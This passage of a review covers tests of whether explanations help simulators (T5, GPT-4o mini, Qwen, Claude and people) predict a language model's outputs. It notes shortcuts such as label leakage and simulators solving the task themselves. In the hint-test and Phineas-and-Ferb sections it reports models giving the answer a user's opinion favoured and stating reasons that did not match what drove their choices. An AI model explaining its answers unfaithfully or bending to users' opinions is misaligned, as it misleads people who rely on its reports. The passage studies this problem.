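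| Simulator | Gain from the bare label: e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | Change when its meaning changes: e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | Gap between right and wrong predictions: e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task model itself | −7.3 | −34.4 | 12.5 | 26.9 | 6.8 | 23.4 |
| Pretrained, learns correct labels | −1.7 | 17.9 | 40.5 | 83.1 | 20.2 | 27.6 |
| Pretrained, learns outputs | 9.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 | 15.1 | 33.0 | 23.2 |
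| Random start, learns outputs | 54.8 | 23.8 | 40.8 | 26.2 | 1.9 | 5.4 |

The task model could not meet the first requirement, because it always predicts its own output correctly without an explanation, so adding one can only lower its accuracy. The two pretrained pairs failed the third requirement. The pair that starts from random weights did best on the first and third requirements, and the pair that learns correct labels did best overall on the second.

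Chan and colleagues conclude that pretraining mixes the simulator's own knowledge into the score. On e-SNLI, the pretrained pair that learns outputs gained only 9.1 points from being given the answer, presumably because it could already predict about nine in ten outputs from the sentences. It mostly predicts the correct label, so the bare label adds little when the task model is right and a lot when it is wrong, which would explain the 33-point gap.

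Starting from random weights removes this knowledge, but it also removes most of the simulator's ability to understand an explanation. CoS-E 1.0 has three answer options, so guessing is right about a third of the time. If the fourth pair started near that accuracy, a gain of 23.8 points raised it to only about 57%, even when its input contained the answer. A simulator that so often misses an answer it has been given is unlikely to follow an argument.

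The researchers also tested the idea on five people with 50 CoS-E questions. To imitate a simulator without prior knowledge, they replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet ("hello" became "ifmmp"). The bare label raised people's accuracy by 71.6 points on the coded text and by 51.6 points on ordinary text. People who can't read a question can only match strings of letters, so the larger gain measures copying.

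The first requirement is also the reverse of the test in *RORA*, where a good metric should give a bare label a low score, so the two can't both be right for the same purpose. A bare label is perfectly consistent with the prediction, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it reveals very little about how a model reached its answer. They recommend that researchers look beyond consistency.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

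General-purpose language models have far more prior knowledge to use in a test than T5 does. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare methods for producing concept-based explanations of text classifiers. A concept here is a direction in the classifier's internal activations, which researchers describe by listing words that activate it strongly. For example, a classifier that guesses occupations from short biographies might have a concept described by "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counts in favor of "dentist".

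The test has three phases and resembles Hase and Bansal's forward test. First, the simulator reads a description of the task, with or without a list of the concepts that matter for each class. In most versions, it then sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts without explanations. The researchers choose the 40 texts so that the classifier is wrong on half.

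The low cost makes large comparisons possible. The researchers ran 24,560 settings with GPT-4o mini for about seven dollars. They repeated a smaller set with two Gemini models, and the same method ranked first with all three simulators.

When the prompts used real class names, however, adding explanations did not measurably change GPT-4o mini's scores. Explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". They suspected that GPT-4o mini was otherwise classifying the texts itself instead of using the explanations. They also noted that nobody had shown that people would rank the methods in the same order.

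In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated the shortcut by repeating the test on six datasets with four newer simulators of up to about 15 billion parameters. They also added lists of important words and written rationales. A separate small language model wrote the rationales for the classifiers' predictions, so they were not self-explanations.

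Concepts generally raised accuracy by one to three points for three of the four simulators (Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B and Phi-4). Important words significantly helped only Qwen, and rationales did not reliably help any simulator. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with every kind of explanation.

Several results suggest that the simulators were mostly solving the task themselves. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet with only the task description and the real class names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors. These simulators were given none of the classifier's predictions, so the same texts are presumably hard for both models.

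The shortcut is easier to see on IMDB, a set of film reviews. The simulators' predictions matched the classifier's output only 45% to 53% of the time. But when the simulators saw just the task description, alone or with the list of concepts, their predictions matched the correct label more than 90% of the time. They were classifying the reviews correctly instead of predicting the classifier's output, which was wrong half the time.

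The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. For "dentist", one method showed a concept described by words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against the class. Another showed the concept about dentistry and teeth, which counted in favor of it. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the test that included dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explicitly telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when the simulator disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores.

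Explanations helped most on an emotion dataset whose labels are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. This fits the shortcut hypothesis, because a simulator that can't easily solve the task itself should rely more on the explanation.

Poché and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that the simulators don't use the explanations. The explanations may have contained little information the simulators didn't already have. Predictions under different prompts agreed 77% to 90% of the time, so a fair number changed, though some of the changes may have been random.

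A small average gain can also hide changes that cancel out. When Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 written descriptions of a model's activations, its overall score barely changed. But the descriptions changed 16% of its answers about prompt edits that affected the model's behavior, and its accuracy on those edits fell from 73% to 63%. They also changed 10% of its answers about edits that had no effect, where its accuracy rose from 74% to 81%. Opus used the descriptions, but mostly to conclude that an edit would make no difference.

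The shortcut matters less in some tests. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations removed up to about a third of the simulators' errors. Their simulators had access to the explanation while predicting, whereas ConSim's had to apply explanations of earlier texts to new ones. It is also harder to predict from a short profile whether an employee will leave than to tell whether a film review is positive.

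### Hiding the class names

If the class names are hidden, a simulator has to find out what each label means before it can give the correct one. ConSim hides the names for this reason, but Poché and colleagues showed that hiding them creates a second shortcut. They added a baseline in which each concept is the name of a class, so the explanation of "Class_0" is "surgeon". This reveals what "Class_0" means but nothing about how the classifier works.

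With the baseline, the simulator's average accuracy was 13.8 points higher than with no explanation and 2.2 points higher than with the best real method. When the class names were visible, the baseline changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. The best real method's advantage of about 11.6 points over no explanation could therefore come largely from helping the simulator work out what the labels mean. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't solve this, because a concept described by "teeth" and "D.D.S." identifies dentists almost as well as the word "dentist" does.

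Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers

- include a larger share of the task model's errors in the test,
- compare every method with a baseline that only leaks the labels,
- use several simulators, report each one's results and prefer the more capable ones,
- repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of an effect as well as its significance, and
- choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

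The first recommendation isn't enough by itself, since the classifier was already wrong on half of the texts in the researchers' tests. They also caution that their findings may not apply to larger simulators or to ones that reason before they answer.

### The same questions for people and models

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compares two model simulators with people. The task models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and explained their answers. A simulator then predicted the task model's answer to a changed version of the question, first without the explanation and then with it.

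The researchers created seven sets of changed questions. Three language models each wrote one set, and the other four sets each used one kind of change: replacing a key term with a related one, replacing a word like "all" with "some", adding relevant facts, or altering an assumption behind the question. For example, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The changed question was whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

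Across all conditions, explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 0.30 for the weaker simulator, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 0.15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. The gain was 0.02 for the study's 28 human participants, who saw only GPT-4's answers and explanations.

The gains for models and people aren't directly comparable, because people had to choose yes or no, while models could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. The table shows results for GPT-4's answers, averaged over the seven sets of questions. The models read GPT-4's chains of thought, while the people read both chains of thought and explanations written afterwards. The last column shows what the accuracy would have been if the simulator had tossed a coin whenever it declined.

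| Simulator | Guesses made, without and with explanation | Accuracy if declining counts as wrong | Accuracy with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52%, 85% | 44%, 74% | 68%, 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64%, 81% | 54%, 70% | 72%, 79% |
| 28 people | 100%, 100% | 61%, 63% | 61%, 63% |

Replacing declined answers with coin tosses would cut the simulators' gains by about half, to 13 and 7 points. Much of the published improvement therefore comes from explanations making the simulators more willing to answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4.1 after reading the explanations (74% against 70%) because GPT-4.1 declined more often. The two were about equally accurate when they guessed.

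The exact figures warrant some caution because, in one condition outside the table, the published accuracy (72.7%) is higher than the share of questions on which the simulator guessed (69.8%). This is impossible if declining to guess counts as wrong.

Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain, as Mayne and colleagues do, still gives different results for the two simulators. The normalized gain, calculated from the published scores for these chains of thought, is 53% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 35% for GPT-4.1.

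The gain for people is too small to distinguish from zero. With seven sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.026 if all the answers are independent, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to +0.07. The answers are not independent, however. People judged the same questions twice, which could make the true margin of error smaller, and each person judged several questions, which could make it larger. Part of any gain could also come from seeing the questions a second time, since no group repeated them without explanations.

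Results for the separate sets are even less certain. People's accuracy changed by between -2 and +6 percentage points, with standard errors of 5 to 7 points. On questions that altered an assumption, people scored below the 50% expected from guessing, with 36% correct before seeing the explanation and 40% after.

People's confidence rose much more than their accuracy, and their written reasons suggest how an explanation can be convincing without being useful. Some participants successfully applied a criterion stated in the explanation. But one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous. The researchers use this example to show how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

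The model simulators were also poor at matching people's predictions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer as people in 60.1% of cases without explanations and 59.1% with them. GPT-4.1 averaged about 57% in both conditions. Agreement would be roughly this high even if the simulators' errors were unrelated to people's. For example, if people are right 63% of the time and a simulator is right 85% of the time, unrelated errors would lead them to agree on about 59% of yes-or-no questions. The study therefore gives no sign that the models were reasoning as people do. The human check of LAS was only slightly more encouraging, with a correlation of 0.29 between which explanations helped T5 and which helped the researchers.

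Explanations also reduced the model simulators' tendency to predict that GPT-4 would repeat its original answer. In one set of questions where that answer was wrong, GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated it 30 percentage points less often when given the explanations. Mayne and colleagues' simulators instead predicted too often that the answer would change. In both studies, some of the benefit of explanations may have come from correcting a simulator's bias that people might not share.

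Even the ranking of different kinds of explanation varies between studies. Here, explanations written after the answer helped the model simulators slightly more than chains of thought did. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, chains of thought helped far more than explanations written after the answer, possibly because the chains repeated facts from a passage that the changed question also used.

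People can also predict a model's answers without using its explanations. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that it is hard to make sure people rely on the explanation and not on their own knowledge of the world. Participants in the StrategyQA study were told to guess the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong, but someone who knows how heavy an Oscar is can't easily ignore that knowledge.

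### Explanations that help weak simulators and mislead strong ones

Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the results of their prompt-editing experiments and found that the same explanations can help one simulator and harm another. Their agent typically ran 5 to 15 of these experiments to find the cause of an unexpected behavior, and a separate judge checked whether the results supported the agent's conclusion.

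In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when it was moved to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A simulator that relied on the stated reason would have predicted the same choice after the move.

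Each training example listed the causes that the experiments supported, the ones they ruled out and the evidence for each. Five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would change a model's behavior in new cases, once from the conversation alone and once with the model's explanation as well.

The explanations did not help before training, but afterward they made the weakest simulators more accurate and the strongest ones less accurate. A strong simulator can already predict fairly well from the conversation, so relying on a confident but wrong explanation can reduce its accuracy more than a weak simulator's.

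This is good evidence that strong simulators use explanations in at least some tests, since an explanation can't mislead a simulator that ignores it. The result also means the choice of simulator can reverse a study's conclusion. The researchers would have concluded that training improved the explanations if they had used only the weakest simulators, and the opposite if they had used only the strongest.

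The researchers also used a hint test, which doesn't need a simulator. They added a cue to a prompt, such as the user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute or a professor's supposed answer to an exam question. They sampled ten responses with the cue and ten without, then applied the 50-point and 15-point thresholds from their other experiments to decide whether the cue had influenced the answer. In every test case, the model had given the answer that the cue favored.

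They then asked the model why it had given its answer, and a language model judged whether the explanation attributed the answer to the cue. A good explanation should do this only when the cue influenced the answer. This was true in half of the cases, so always citing the cue is no better than never citing it.

Training raised the accuracy of the larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 59% to 68%. Opus 4.8, a separate model that explained the same responses, reached 64%. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did not improve. On the personal disputes, it attributed the response to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of the cases where it had not, while Opus did so in every case.

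For the smaller model, the hint test and the strong simulators both indicate that training did not make the explanations more accurate. For the larger model, the two tests give different results, possibly because their prompts are so different. A hint prompt is short and contains one obvious possible cause, while an ordinary conversation may contain many. Karvonen and colleagues also think their results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' positive results because of the choice of tasks, since explaining a classification of a short profile is different from explaining an odd mistake in a long conversation.

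Highly capable simulators can also react differently to the same kind of information. The written descriptions of activations lowered AUROC only slightly for Opus 4.8 (from 0.814 to 0.808) and GPT-5.5 (from 0.819 to 0.812), but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 0.793 to 0.654. A researcher who had used only Gemini would have called the descriptions harmful, while the other two results suggest that they make almost no difference.
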